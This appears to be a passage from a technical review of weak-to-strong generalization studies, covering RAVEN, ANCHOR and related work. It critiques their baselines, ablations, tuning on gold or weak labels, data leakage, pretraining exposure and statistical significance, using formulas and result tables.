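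RAVEN also has to estimate, without gold labels, which of several supervisors are reliable, so FlyingSquid would be a natural baseline. FlyingSquid handles only two classes, which is enough for Camelyon17. Jeon and colleagues compare RAVEN with other weak-to-strong methods, but not with general methods for noisy labels or domain adaptation. Such controls can be informative. In the preference study, ordinary ways of limiting training reproduced much of ANCHOR's benefit.

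### The outperforming ratio

The fifth comparator in the table is the one behind the outperforming ratio (OPR) of Dong and colleagues:

$$\text{OPR}=\frac{\text{excess risk of the strong model trained on the supervisor's gold labels}}{\text{excess risk of the student}}$$

Excess risk is the expected squared distance between a model's prediction and the true value, excluding label noise. The ratio compares these errors, and a value above 1 means the student's is lower. When the ratio is below 1, the team recommends training the strong model directly on the gold labels, which is then more accurate and takes fewer resources.

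Their theory concerns regression on fixed pretrained features. The supervisor learns from n gold labels and uses d<sub>w</sub> dimensions of its features. The student learns from N weak labels and uses d<sub>s</sub> dimensions, and d measures how many of these the two models share. If both models can represent the task almost perfectly, the remaining errors come from the label noise σ²:

$$\text{supervisor: }\frac{\sigma^2 d_w}{n-d_w-1}$$

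$$\text{student: }\frac{\sigma^2}{n-d_w-1}\left(d+\frac{d_s}{N}(d_w-d)\right)$$

$$\text{strong model on gold labels: }\frac{\sigma^2 d_s}{n-d_s-1}$$

The student learns the supervisor's random error in the shared dimensions, and adding more weak labels does not remove it. In the other dimensions, the supervisor's errors act as unrelated noise and average out as N grows.

The team's simulations used 100 dimensions for the student and 200 for the supervisor, and varied the overlap. The table applies the formulas to these dimensions, using 400 gold labels and unlimited weak labels as an illustration. The errors are in units of σ², and the ceiling's error is zero.

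| Shared dimensions | Supervisor | Student | Strong model on gold labels | PGR | OPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.01 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 95% | 6.7 |
| 90 | 1.01 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 55% | 0.74 |

PGR is calculated here from errors instead of accuracies. In the second row, the student recovers more than half of the gap, which most papers would count as a success, but the same strong model would have had a smaller error without the weak supervisor. Dong and colleagues found the same pattern in their high-overlap simulations, where the student beat its supervisor but not the directly trained model.

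The ratio also depends on n, the number of gold labels the supervisor had. Even with little overlap, the directly trained model eventually overtook the student as n increased. More gold labels reduce random error in all the models, but the student can also learn errors caused by the limits of the supervisor's features, which more labels don't remove.

Experiments on real data gave similar results. The team estimated people's ages from face photographs, with ResNet models as supervisors and CLIP as the student. Both PGR and OPR fell as the number of gold labels grew. Adding random noise to the gold labels raised both, and it also did so when the team classified coloured digits and sentences from film reviews. Weak-to-strong training therefore looks best against direct training when gold labels are few and noisy. A paper that reports an OPR should also give the number of gold labels.

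### Whether the gold labels count as available

Under the original design, a strong model trained directly on the supervisor's gold labels would usually outperform the weak-to-strong student. Burns and colleagues split each language dataset at random between supervisor and student, so the directly trained model should roughly match the ceiling. Any student clearly below the ceiling would then have an OPR below 1, even if its PGR were high.

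This does not refute the experiment, because the weak supervisor stands in for a person whose knowledge isn't available as a dataset. The gold labels exist only because researchers needed a way to produce a supervisor of limited ability.

But many papers also claim a practical benefit. Jeon and colleagues suggest that GPT-4-level supervision could simplify aligning GPT-5 today. A developer who trained the weaker model on gold labels still has those labels and should use them. A hospital should likewise use the confirmed diagnoses it holds for old scans. Even within the analogy, people can reliably provide gold labels for easy cases. In the easy-to-hard experiments of Agrawal and colleagues, gold labels on easy cases alone produced most of the gain that students made with one supervisor.

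Both sides are right, because whether a study needs this baseline depends on what it claims. A paper that recommends weak-to-strong training to developers or hospitals needs it, while an experiment about supervising systems more capable than people does not.

A distribution shift makes the outcome harder to predict, and Dong and colleagues draw all their data from one distribution. On iWildCam, a directly trained DINO model would have more than ten times as many training photographs as RAVEN's student, all correctly labeled, but it would be tested on photographs from unfamiliar cameras. The student trains on photographs from the new cameras, but more than half of its labels are probably wrong.

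Direct training would have to beat the 52.79 per cent that RAVEN scores with three supervisors. AlexNet reached 43.83 per cent with the same gold labels, and DINO's features are much better. The missing run would need little computing time, because a linear classifier trains quickly on stored DINO features. The team's weak-to-strong runs on images took at most an hour each on a single graphics card.

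### Three supervisors account for most of RAVEN's gain

RAVEN differs from naive training in that it uses several supervisors, starts with the images they agree on, and then adjusts how much weight each supervisor gets. Jeon and colleagues tested these parts separately in an ablation, which adds or removes one component at a time. The row for agreed images alone comes from a related experiment on the training schedule.

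| Accuracy | iWildCam | Camelyon17 | FMoW | Mean | Mean PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive training, one supervisor | 46.82 | 67.83 | 25.68 | 46.78 | 1.80 |
| Uniform ensemble of three | 49.56 | 72.18 | 27.54 | 49.76 | 10.39 |
| Ensemble, agreed images only | 50.27 | 71.66 | 28.38 | 50.10 | 11.13 |
| Ensemble with warm-up | 49.75 | 74.05 | 27.72 | 50.51 | 10.67 |
| Ensemble with adaptive weights | 52.07 | 72.28 | 29.77 | 51.37 | 14.28 |
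| Full RAVEN | 52.79 | 73.67 | 29.46 | 51.97 | 16.09 |

(The ensemble's accuracy on iWildCam is 49.56 per cent here but 49.38 in the team's main results.)

Full RAVEN raises mean PGR from 1.80 to 16.09 per cent. Replacing one supervisor with a plain average of three accounts for 8.59 of these 14.29 percentage points, or 60 per cent. The same change accounts for 2.98 of the 5.19 points gained in accuracy, or 57 per cent. The share varies by dataset, from 46 per cent on iWildCam to about 75 per cent on Camelyon17.

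Comparing RAVEN with naive training mixes the effect of its new ideas with the benefit of extra supervisors. The right baseline for judging the new ideas is the uniform ensemble with the same three supervisors, which RAVEN beats by 2.21 points. Adaptive weights contribute more of this lead than the warm-up does. On their own they add 1.61 points, almost entirely on iWildCam and FMoW.

On Camelyon17, the warm-up alone scored higher than the full method, although its printed PGR does not show this. The warm-up raised accuracy by 1.87 points. With a gap of 31 points, that should raise PGR by about 6 percentage points, but the printed PGR rises only from 17.13 to 17.24. If the accuracy is correct, the warm-up's PGR should be about 23 per cent on this dataset, and its mean PGR about 12.6 per cent instead of 10.67.

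Discarding every image on which the supervisors disagree is about the simplest remedy for noisy labels, and it has no weights to learn. It gave slightly better students than averaging the labels on all images, so any more elaborate method should have to beat it.

The ablation can't show why three supervisors help so much. Averaging may produce better labels, or it may leave errors that are harder for the student to copy. Measuring the accuracy of the averaged labels would help distinguish these explanations. Choosing the supervisor well helps even more than averaging, since students of the best single supervisor did almost as well as full RAVEN.

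### What counts as equal

The methods in the RAVEN experiments did not all have the same resources. The table covers the team's main experiments on classification.

| Method | Supervisors, images | Supervisors, text | Domain labels | Additional model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive training and both confidence losses | 1 | 1 | No | None |
| Bootstrapping | 1 | 1 | No | Mid-sized: DINO ResNet-50, or a language model with 3 billion parameters |
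| Uniform and Bayesian ensembles | 3 | 3 | No | None |
| RAVEN | 3, or 5 to 7 | 3 | No | None |
| Co-supervised learning | 5 or 7 | 3 | Yes | None |

Co-supervised learning trains specialists using domain labels, which record the camera, hospital, period or reviewer each example came from. Jeon and colleagues treat this as an advantage for co-supervised learning, and the larger version of RAVEN matches its number of supervisors. But their main results include the uniform ensemble only with three supervisors, so they don't show how close a uniform ensemble of seven would come to the larger RAVEN's accuracy. Using five or seven supervisors instead of three raised RAVEN's mean accuracy by 1.6 points, not much less than the gain from adding both its warm-up and its weights to the uniform ensemble.

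Counting supervisors isn't the only way to count. Co-supervised learning starts with one supervisor trained on all domains, and each specialist at the next level trains on half of the domains of the level above. Seven supervisors would fit one generalist, two specialists and four narrower ones. If the domains were equally large, these seven would together process

$$1+2\times\tfrac12+4\times\tfrac14=3$$

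times the source data, the same as three supervisors trained on everything. By training data, co-supervised learning with seven supervisors would match RAVEN with three. By the number of labels on the fine-tuning data, it would match RAVEN with seven.

The number of labels would matter most with human supervisors, because people would have to produce them. On iWildCam, three supervisors who each label the same 10,500 photographs supply 31,500 labels. With the same effort, one person could label 31,500 different photographs, and a student might learn more from those than from three labels on each of the original 10,500. This trade-off doesn't arise in existing experiments because small models label data with very little effort. The slow part is training the supervisors, which took up to a day each on images.

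Bootstrapping uses only one supervisor but needs a mid-sized model. Someone with the gold labels could train that model on them directly and use it as a better supervisor from the start, so the argument about direct training also applies to mid-sized models.

Researchers also try more settings for some methods than for others. For images, RAVEN's search ranges include four learning rates for the student, four for the weights, three warm-up lengths and four training lengths, or 192 combinations. Naive training with the same student learning rates and training lengths has 16. More runs give a method more chances of a lucky result, so the baseline should get a comparable number of runs, for example by repeating its settings with different seeds.

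Additional gold labels are the least visible extra. Lang and colleagues train the classifier in their selective method on another dataset with gold labels, which the competing loss functions do not use. The choice of that dataset affects the ranking. On BoolQ, with a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen supervisor, the best rival loss scored 83.33 per cent:

| Additional gold-labelled dataset | SciQ | BoolQ |
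|---|---|---|
| ARC (science questions) | 90.60 | 83.39 |
| CosmosQA (reading comprehension) | 90.70 | 83.20 |
| Winogrande (common sense) | 89.80 | 82.99 |
| None: best rival loss | 89.60 | 83.33 |

The selective method leads on BoolQ by 0.06 points with ARC and falls behind with either of the other two. It leads on SciQ with all three, but by only 0.20 points with Winogrande. A fairer baseline would train on the same additional questions without selecting among the weak labels. The team's ablation includes a row labelled "MTL", a common abbreviation for multi-task learning, which may be this control. If so, the additional data alone account for 75 per cent of the method's gain over naive training on SciQ, 67 per cent on BoolQ and 36 per cent on CosmosQA.

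### Two verdicts on the Bayesian ensemble

A baseline also has to implement faithfully the method it represents, which is difficult to check. For example, in the RAVEN paper's seven comparisons on reviews and medical exams, students trained with the Bayesian ensemble always scored below their supervisors, by 1.00 to 7.27 points. But Cui and colleagues, who proposed the method, found that it was the best way to combine several supervisors.

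The student was a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. The task was the yes-or-no form of SciQ, with 5,000 examples for the supervisors, 5,000 for the student and 1,000 for the test. The supervisors scored between 68.5 and 73.1 per cent, and the ceiling was 89.8 per cent. Each student's score is an average over three seeds.

| Student's accuracy on SciQ | Without confidence loss | With confidence loss |
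|---|---|---|
| Best student of a single supervisor | 83.2 | 84.3 |
| Plain combination of three | 81.6 | 83.1 |
| Bayesian ensemble of three | 81.9 | 85.0 |
| Plain combination of five | 83.2 | 85.3 |
| FlyingSquid with five | 83.2 | 85.5 |
| Bayesian ensemble of five | 83.1 | 86.6 |

Without the auxiliary confidence loss, the Bayesian method has no real advantage, and five supervisors combined are no better than the best one alone. With the loss, it beats the plain combination by 1.9 points with three supervisors and 1.3 with five. The two added supervisors were also the two most accurate, so the improvement from three to five isn't due only to having more supervisors.

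The method's loss function suggests why so much depends on the additional term. Instead of a single set of class probabilities, the student outputs positive numbers α<sub>1</sub>, …, α<sub>K</sub>, one for each class, that describe a whole distribution of possible opinions. Its predicted probability for class k is α<sub>k</sub>/α<sub>0</sub>, where α<sub>0</sub> is their sum, and a larger α<sub>0</sub> means more certainty. For a weak label k, the main part of the loss is

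$$\log\alpha_0-\log\alpha_k=-\log\frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_0}$$

which is ordinary cross-entropy, the same quantity that the plain combination minimises. What distinguishes the method is a penalty that pushes the student towards uncertainty when its prediction contradicts the label. The strength of this penalty has to suit the task. When Cui and colleagues moved on to text generation, with far more possible outputs, the penalty became too large and they had to rescale it.

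Jeon and colleagues followed the published formulas but wrote their own implementation, starting from another team's code for this kind of uncertainty estimate, although the method's developers have released theirs. The two sets of text experiments differ in several other ways:

| | Cui and colleagues | Jeon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Yes-or-no science questions | Star ratings of reviews, medical exam questions |
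| Distribution shift | None | In five of seven comparisons |
| Supervisors | Three or five, from different model families | Three versions of one model with different random seeds |
| Gap between supervisor and ceiling | 17 to 21 points | 1.6 to 10.7 points |
| Auxiliary confidence loss | Tested with and without | Not specified |

The distribution shift cannot be the main cause of the poor results, because the Bayesian students also fell below their supervisors on familiar reviews, by 3.45 and 4.48 points. On ImageNet, which also had no shift, only the Bayesian student fell below its supervisors.

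Similarity among the supervisors is a more promising explanation. When Jeon and colleagues trained image supervisors with different architectures or on different domains, the Bayesian ensemble had the highest mean accuracy of the methods they compared with RAVEN. But the ensemble also outperformed its supervisors by 6.13 points on iWildCam when the supervisors differed only in their seeds, so lack of variety can't be the whole explanation. A badly scaled penalty could explain the results on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, but is unlikely to explain those on the reviews, which have only five.

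The Meditron result looks more like a failed training run than a weakness of the idea. The 70-billion-parameter student scored 20.90 per cent on the medical exam, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing if the questions had four options. A student that gave the same answer to every question could get this score.

The preference experiments reproduce even less of the original method. Jeon and colleagues ranked two given answers by averaging the log probabilities that three supervisors assigned to each, then trained the student to prefer the higher-ranked one. This follows the last stage of the original procedure but omits the earlier stage in which the student estimates a distribution of opinions. Their version is more favorable to the method in one respect, because they trained the supervisors on preference data and Cui and colleagues did not.

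The two papers are consistent. Jeon and colleagues showed that their implementation of the Bayesian ensemble fails on these text tasks, while Cui and colleagues showed that theirs works on SciQ. Neither result establishes how the ensemble responds to a distribution shift, and RAVEN's large lead over the ensemble on text is weak evidence for RAVEN. The image experiments with varied supervisors are a better test because the ensemble works there. RAVEN's lead in mean accuracy in those experiments was between one and two points.

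Testing the reimplementation on SciQ with the original five supervisors would largely settle why it failed on reviews. A score of about 86.6 per cent would mean that the failure came from the method or the task, and a lower score would mean that it came from the code or the settings.

### Co-supervised learning without a suitable specialist

Jeon and colleagues also state that they changed co-supervised learning. They started from its official code but used Liu and Alahi's version for DomainNet, which divides the data by domain, because it suited their experiments better than the original.

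In the adapted version, the student learns first from the supervisor trained on all domains and then from each level of specialists in turn. The description does not mention the original method's filter for doubtful labels.

The new setting also removes much of the reason for having specialists. On DomainNet, one supervisor specialised in sketches and another in paintings, and the student's data contained both, so every image had a matching specialist. On Camelyon17, the specialists are trained on different old hospitals, but the student's patches all come from a new one, so none of them matches. Specialists may still differ in how well they transfer, but each is trained on less data than a supervisor trained on all the old hospitals.

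The adapted method still came second on the shifted reviews with Llama models, and with seven supervisors on FMoW it beat the uniform ensemble of three by 1.16 points. RAVEN's results show that it outperforms this version of co-supervised learning when no specialist is suited to the new domain, but they don't cover cases where one is, such as when a hospital's new scanner closely resembles one of several older scanners.

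## Labels used for tuning and data already seen in pretraining

A student trained only on weak labels still depends on gold labels if researchers use them to choose the learning rate, the stopping point or the method's own settings. People supervising a system more capable than themselves would not have gold labels to guide these choices. A related problem is that the strong model's pretraining data may include the test questions, or many images like the test images.

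### Two warnings from older research

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested methods that train on several kinds of image, called domains, and are meant to work on a new one. The paper compared published methods on seven datasets, using the same networks and the same search over settings. No method beat ordinary training by more than about one point. The paper also compared three sources of validation data: the training domains, a held-out training domain, and the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider a method incomplete until its developers specify how to choose its settings.

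In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) found that the reported success of methods for learning from noisy labels depended heavily on clean validation labels. When they simply trained on those clean labels, most of the advantage of the elaborate methods disappeared, even with only five clean examples per class.

Weak-to-strong research has followed these warnings unevenly. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues used weak labels to decide when to stop training, as EleutherAI later did. Le and colleagues used source data to choose settings, while Jeon and colleagues used data from the target distribution.

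### What stopping on gold labels is worth

A student's accuracy against gold labels can peak and then fall while the student is still learning to match its weak labels. Burns and colleagues measured the gain from stopping training at the peak. Finding the peak requires gold labels, so they call this "cheating" and do not count it as a valid method.

| Task and method | Compared with | Gain in PGR from stopping on gold labels |
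|---|---|---|
| Preference data, naive training | End of training | About 5 points |
| Language tasks, naive training | End of training | 15 points |
| Language tasks, naive training | Stopping on weak labels | 10 points |
| Language tasks with a large gap, naive training | Stopping on weak labels | 15 points |
| Language tasks with a large gap, confidence loss | Stopping on weak labels | About 5 points |

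On the language tasks, stopping on weak labels therefore captured only about a third of the possible gain. Weak labels are a poor guide because a student scores higher on them by copying the supervisor's mistakes. In the earlier example of a supervisor that is right on 60 of 100 questions, the student that gets 70 right agrees with it on only 78. A search using weak labels would choose a perfect copy of the supervisor over that student.

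The stopping rule also affects the comparison between methods. The last two rows imply that the confidence loss's lead over naive training would shrink by about 10 points if both methods stopped on gold labels. That is small compared with its lead in the most favourable case, but enough to reverse many of the closer rankings in this literature.

Some headline numbers include the benefit of using gold labels to decide when to stop training. On the preference data, naive training usually recovered about a tenth of the gap. The team reached 30 to 40 per cent by first training the student to predict the text of the compared answers, without the preference labels, and then using gold labels to decide when to stop. Only the first step would be available in practice.

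Gold labels can also influence which methods researchers develop. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they checked accuracy against gold labels while developing their methods. To limit the effect, they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of this process. They tuned settings only on smaller models and eight datasets, so the results on the other datasets are a fairer test. For chess, they trained every model for five passes through the data, without early stopping.

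### Gold or weak labels in RAVEN's validation split

Jeon and colleagues set aside a tenth of each shifted image dataset to choose settings for RAVEN and the methods they compared it with, and kept the settings with the lowest validation loss. They do not state whether they calculated this loss against gold or weak labels.

The description of RAVEN leaves open whether validation loss was measured against gold labels or weak labels. The benchmarks come with gold labels, "validation loss" usually means loss against those, and using them would hold all methods to the same standard. But the team emphasises that RAVEN finds the best supervisor without knowing how accurate any of them is. That claim would need a qualification if gold labels from the same cameras had helped to set the learning rate of the weights. Anyone who builds on these results should check the released code to see which labels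 were used.

If the labels are gold, Zhu and colleagues' objection applies with some force. The validation split would hold about 1,500 gold-labelled photographs on iWildCam, 3,500 tissue patches on Camelyon17 and 2,000 satellite images on FMoW. The strong ceiling, which trains on seven times as many labels, is 42 points above RAVEN with three supervisors on iWildCam and 24 points above it on Camelyon17. A linear classifier trained directly on the validation labels would probably score well above RAVEN on both datasets. This is an inference from the ceilings, but training the classifier would take little compute and would test it.

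Tuning on weak labels tends to favour students that copy their supervisors. RAVEN has a further problem because its weak label is a weighted average whose weights differ between settings. The loss can fall because the student has improved, or because the weights have moved towards the supervisor it already agreed with. A fixed average of the supervisors would avoid this problem by giving every setting the same target.

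RAVEN's search was also wider than that of naive training, on text as well as on images. Its ranges for text allow 36 combinations of settings, compared with 6 for the learning rates and training lengths it shares with naive training. Jeon and colleagues report searching the baselines' settings too, but list ranges only for RAVEN's. Trying more settings gives more chances to find a good student when gold labels are used to choose among them, but with weak labels it may only give more chances to find a student that closely imitates its weak supervisor.

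### Cameras, slides and reviewers on both sides of a split

Jeon and colleagues do not mention keeping images from the same camera or tissue slide together in their random split, so they probably split image by image.

On that reading, the overlap is almost certain. The iWildCam validation set has about 470 photographs per camera on average, and 70 per cent of all photographs go to fine-tuning, so nearly every camera in the test would also be in the student's training data. The Camelyon17 patches come from ten slides, each with thousands of patches, so every slide would almost certainly be in both the training and test data. Most Amazon reviewers would also be in both.

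Wildlife cameras add a more specific risk because they often take several pictures in quick succession. If one of three nearly identical frames of the same deer is in the test set, the chance that at least one of the other two is in the fine-tuning data is 1 − 0.3², or 91 per cent. Koh and colleagues guarded against this in iWildCam's official in-distribution sets by using images from different days than those in the training set.

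Leakage of this kind usually inflates scores, but here it should help the ceiling more than the student. The ceiling trains on the near-duplicate with its gold label, whereas the student trains on it with a weak label, which on iWildCam is wrong more often than right. The student may therefore learn a mistake and repeat it on the test, which would widen the gap between student and ceiling and lower PGR. The high ceilings on iWildCam and Camelyon17 are consistent with this, but training on gold labels from the same cameras and hospital would make the task easier even without near-duplicates.

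The remedy is to keep all the data from each camera, slide or reviewer in one part of the split, as Burns and colleagues did with questions that share a passage. This would leave six or seven cameras for the test on iWildCam, but only two slides on Camelyon17, which is too few for a stable result.

Datasets that are supposed to differ can also overlap. In the preference study, RAIL and Anthropic Harmless are worth checking for shared prompts, because the work that Le and colleagues cite for RAIL evaluates data from Anthropic and the two datasets have similar average prompt lengths (137 and 149 tokens). They may not share any prompts, but if they do, transfer between them is easier than it appears.

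### How Le and colleagues chose the anchoring strength

Le and colleagues did not use target examples to tune their reward models. They chose ANCHOR's penalty strength from three values by testing Llama models on HelpSteer3's validation data, then used that value for every dataset and both model families. They do not specify whether the validation labels are gold or weak. Whether they are gold matters less here than for RAVEN, because a developer in this situation already has the gold source labels used to train the supervisor.

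The choice of value does not seem to have depended on which test the team used, since that value also did best or tied for best on unfamiliar data.

Still, much of ANCHOR's advantage on unfamiliar data comes from the setting used for tuning, Llama models trained on HelpSteer3. ANCHOR led naive training by an average of 0.92 points across the 24 transfers to unfamiliar data. The two transfers from the tuning setting had leads of 6.73 and 3.13 points. Without them, the average lead falls to about 0.6 points, calculated from the paper's accuracies. On familiar data, leaving out the same source and model family changes the lead only from 1.12 to 1.05 points. Two transfers are too few to show that tuning caused the difference, but 0.6 points is the better estimate for a new dataset.

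All methods used the same learning rate and trained for three passes, with no early stopping in the main comparison. Using the same settings doesn't mean the methods were equally well tuned. In the OpenAI experiments, naive training was the method most vulnerable to a fixed stopping point, and using source validation data to decide when to stop improved it in the Llama and HelpSteer3 control.

Tuning on the source can also select the wrong variant for a particular target. On the source dataset, HelpSteer3, anchoring the final layer gave a raw gain of 3.57 points, compared with 2.14 for the middle layers, so tuning there would select the final layer. That choice gained 3.77 points on Anthropic Helpful but lost 0.29 on UltraFeedback. A developer without target labels has to accept such losses, so a fair test should include them.

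### Three levels of access to labels

A paper should declare which gold labels its authors allowed themselves when they chose settings, stopping points and method variants. Three levels cover most cases:

| Access | What may guide the choice | Situation it imitates | Control to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Settings fixed in advance, or weak labels | Nobody can check the task reliably | The same method at its last checkpoint |
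| Source only | Gold labels from the supervisor's data | A hospital has confirmed diagnoses for old scans only | The strong model trained on the source labels |
| A few target labels | A stated number of gold labels from the new data | Experts confirm some of the new scans | The strong model trained on those few labels |

The level "none" can still apply when gold labels are used to train a supervisor that stands in for a person. It can also apply when gold labels are used for the final test, as long as nobody makes choices with the test labels.

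Burns and colleagues' language experiments come closest to "none" on the held-out tasks, although they had gold labels for the eight datasets they tuned on. The preference study belongs under "source only". RAVEN's image results belong under "a few target labels" (up to 3,500) if the validation labels are gold, and under "none" if they are weak.

Source labels are more useful for tuning if researchers imitate the shift within the source data. The source data for iWildCam come from 243 cameras. Researchers could train a supervisor on photographs from 200 of them, have it label photographs from the other 43, and choose the student's settings by accuracy against the gold labels for those photographs. This adapts the held-out-domain approach that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested, and it uses no labels from the final target cameras. However, researchers would have to train extra supervisors.

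### A shift for the supervisor may be familiar to the student

Researchers define a shift relative to the fine-tuning data, but the strong model has already been trained on its pretraining data. Those data can contain the test inputs with their answers, the inputs alone, or only similar material. Only the first directly exposes the model to the answers, but the other two can also make a supposedly unfamiliar test familiar to it.

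Burns and colleagues consider it highly likely that GPT-4's pretraining data contained science questions similar to those in SciQ. They know more precisely what was in the chess pretraining data, which included games by players rated 1800 or higher, in the same notation as the puzzles. These games record the moves people played, which are not always the best ones, so they would not give the models an answer key.

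Burns and colleagues worry that the pretraining data already included human demonstrations of the abilities these tests measure. A future model might instead gain superhuman abilities through reinforcement learning, with no human examples to imitate, and those abilities could be harder to bring out with weak labels. They expect seeing demonstrations in pretraining to help prompting more than fine-tuning, though they had not tested this.

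"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" offers its ImageNet experiment as a partial answer to the concern that a student may have seen the answers in pretraining. The DINO student outperformed its supervisor, AlexNet, without having seen category labels in pretraining, so memorised answers can't explain the result. The images were still familiar to DINO, however, because it had learned its features from ImageNet's training photographs. ImageNet's creators also collected those photographs category by category, so even without labels the collection is organised around the categories that the student later has to learn.

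DINO's training also affects how to interpret the corruption tests. It makes random changes to each photograph, including to its brightness, contrast and colour saturation, and trains the network to represent the altered versions similarly. The table uses the accuracies that Jeon and colleagues report for the original AlexNet and for a DINO classifier trained on gold labels.

| Photographs | AlexNet | Loss from clean | DINO with gold labels | Loss from clean |
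|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 56.26 | – | 64.00 | – |
| Altered saturation | 45.72 | 10.54 | 59.68 | 4.32 |
| Altered brightness | 42.70 | 13.56 | 58.62 | 5.38 |
| Altered contrast | 9.18 | 47.08 | 52.04 | 11.96 |
| Gaussian noise | 5.06 | 51.20 | 40.06 | 23.94 |
| Glass blur | 10.68 | 45.58 | 30.92 | 33.08 |

Altered contrast is a severe shift for AlexNet but a fairly mild one for DINO's features, while glass blur damages both. The comparison favours DINO because its classifier trained on the corrupted photographs, whereas AlexNet trained on clean ones. Training a DINO classifier on clean photographs and testing it on corrupted ones would measure the student's own shift more fairly. Familiarity alone was not enough for the student to overcome poor labels, however. It gained about one point on the altered-contrast photographs, where only 9 per cent of the labels were right.

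It is harder to establish what data a language model saw in pretraining. The Amazon reviews and medical exam questions were public before the Llama and Qwen models in the RAVEN experiments appeared, so pretraining may have included some of them, perhaps with ratings or answers. Questions written after the strong model's training cutoff would give a cleaner test.

In the preference study, Le and colleagues describe their strong model as pretrained, but the Llama version is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions and match human preferences. ANCHOR keeps the student close to this model, so some of what it preserves may come from that earlier preference training. The target datasets may also be less new to the student than to a model fresh from pretraining. Repeating the experiment with the base version of Llama would separate the effects of pretraining from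 those of Meta's later training.

### Pretraining as a condition for the effect

Removing all relevant data from pretraining would probably remove weak-to-strong generalization too. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that pretraining is what lets a student surpass its supervisor. In their theory, the right answer depends on one direction v<sub>*</sub> in the space of inputs, and a model has learned the task when its own direction w is close to v<sub>*</sub>. Pretraining uses only unlabelled inputs, but these vary more along one direction than along others. If that direction is close enough to v<sub>*</sub>, the student starts with w near v<sub>*</sub>.

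Without this head start, the student's direction is random. In 10,000 dimensions, a random direction typically has a correlation of about 0.01 with v<sub>*</sub>, an angle of more than 89 degrees. For the difficult tasks in the theory, a model that starts there learns essentially nothing from a number of examples proportional to the number of dimensions, even with gold labels. Close to the right answer, the average training gradient on weak labels satisfies

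$$\langle\nabla L(w),\,w-v_*\rangle\;\ge\;\mu\lVert w-v_*\rVert^2-\phi\lVert w-v_*\rVert$$

where μ is the strength of the pull towards the right answer and φ limits the bias from the weak labels. The right-hand side is positive as long as the distance from v<sub>*</sub> exceeds φ/μ. Training is then sure to pull the student towards the right answer until it reaches that distance, where the supervisor's bias can cancel the pull. This matches the pattern of early improvement followed by a plateau. The proof guarantees it only for students that start within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of v<sub>*</sub>, depending on the task, but in simulations it held for starting angles of up to about 50 degrees.

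Yao and colleagues then tested hundreds of intermediate checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo, two families of openly released language models. Students from early checkpoints failed to surpass their supervisors, but as pretraining went on, students began to succeed fairly abruptly. Their success also correlated with how well the model represented concepts as directions in its internal activations.

The theory covers tasks with no simple linear or quadratic pattern to learn from, and the team notes that other work has derived weak-to-strong gains without pretraining under different assumptions. The theory also uses one input distribution throughout. If that distribution shifted, the direction that pretraining emphasised might no longer suit the data.

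The checkpoint results alone cannot separate general ability from exposure to the test, because later checkpoints have been trained on more text of every kind, including any text that resembles the test questions. The training text for Pythia and OLMo is public, so researchers could search it for each test question and check whether the transition also appears on questions that the models had not yet been trained on.

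## Random variation and statistical tests

Even when two methods have equal resources and equally careful tuning, the worse one can score higher by chance. Accuracy changes a little with the random seed, which sets a model's starting weights and the order of its training data, and with the sample of test questions.

### Four sources of variation

| Source | What differs when researchers repeat the experiment | How to measure it |
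|---|---|---|
| The supervisor's seed | The errors in the weak labels | Train several supervisors, each with its own students |
| The student's seed | What a student learns from the same labels | Train several students on one supervisor's labels |
| The test items | How many questions happen to suit each model | Calculate it from the number of items, or resample them |
| The datasets | Whether the tasks suit the method | Add datasets |

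A standard deviation reflects only the factors that researchers vary between runs. On photographs with elastic distortion, Jeon and colleagues report a PGR of 19.56 ± 2.34 per cent for naive training over five random splits of the data, with the original AlexNet as supervisor. Over five AlexNet supervisors with retrained final layers, the PGR is −1.34 ± 0.78 per cent. The means differ by about 21 percentage points, many times either standard deviation. Neither standard deviation reflects the effect of retraining the final layer, because neither experiment varied whether it was retrained.

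Papers don't always make clear what variation a printed ± covers. On iWildCam, the naive students have a mean accuracy of 46.82 per cent and a standard deviation of 1.56 points over ten runs. No value among ten can be more than 2.85 standard deviations above their mean, so none of these students could have scored above 51.3 per cent. Yet in the same paper, the students that learned from the best supervisor in each group of three average 53.18 per cent. The two experiments may have used different settings, or the standard deviation may leave out part of the variation between supervisors.

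### Why supervisors diverge on unfamiliar data

Jeon and colleagues trained ten supervisors for each image dataset. On in-distribution validation data, the accuracies of all ten were within 2 points of a shared value, so their standard deviation can't have been much above 2 points. On out-of-distribution data, the standard deviation was 6.63 points on iWildCam, 5.16 on Camelyon17 and 2.91 on FMoW.

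One likely reason scores vary more on unfamiliar data is that researchers choose settings and stopping points by accuracy on familiar data. This pushes every supervisor towards the same score there, but not elsewhere. One network may recognise deer by their shape and another partly by the vegetation around the old cameras, and both can do equally well until the cameras change. Jeon and colleagues also found that different supervisors did best at different new cameras, so the seed affects where a supervisor fails as well as how often.

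The spread doesn't grow under every shift. On the shifted Amazon reviews, the supervisors stayed almost equally accurate.

A large spread among supervisors makes the floor of PGR uncertain. The standard error of a mean measures how far the mean would typically move if researchers repeated the whole experiment. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of independent runs. For ten iWildCam supervisors it is 6.63 ÷ √10, or 2.1 points, while naive students gained 3.0 points over these supervisors. A study with a single supervisor could have put the floor 6 or 7 points too low or too high and reported a large gain or a large loss.

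### RAVEN against the uniform ensemble

The fairest test of RAVEN's new ideas is against the uniform ensemble. The paper prints means and standard deviations over ten runs, which is enough for a simple test. If the runs are independent, the test statistic is

$$t=\frac{\text{mean}_{\text{RAVEN}}-\text{mean}_{\text{ensemble}}}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_{\text{RAVEN}}^2+s_{\text{ensemble}}^2}{10}}}$$

where each s is a standard deviation. On iWildCam, the difference is 52.79 − 49.38 = 3.41 points and its standard error is √((3.92² + 3.04²) ÷ 10) = 1.57 points, so t is 2.17. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the methods were equally good. The tests in this table are new calculations from the printed figures.

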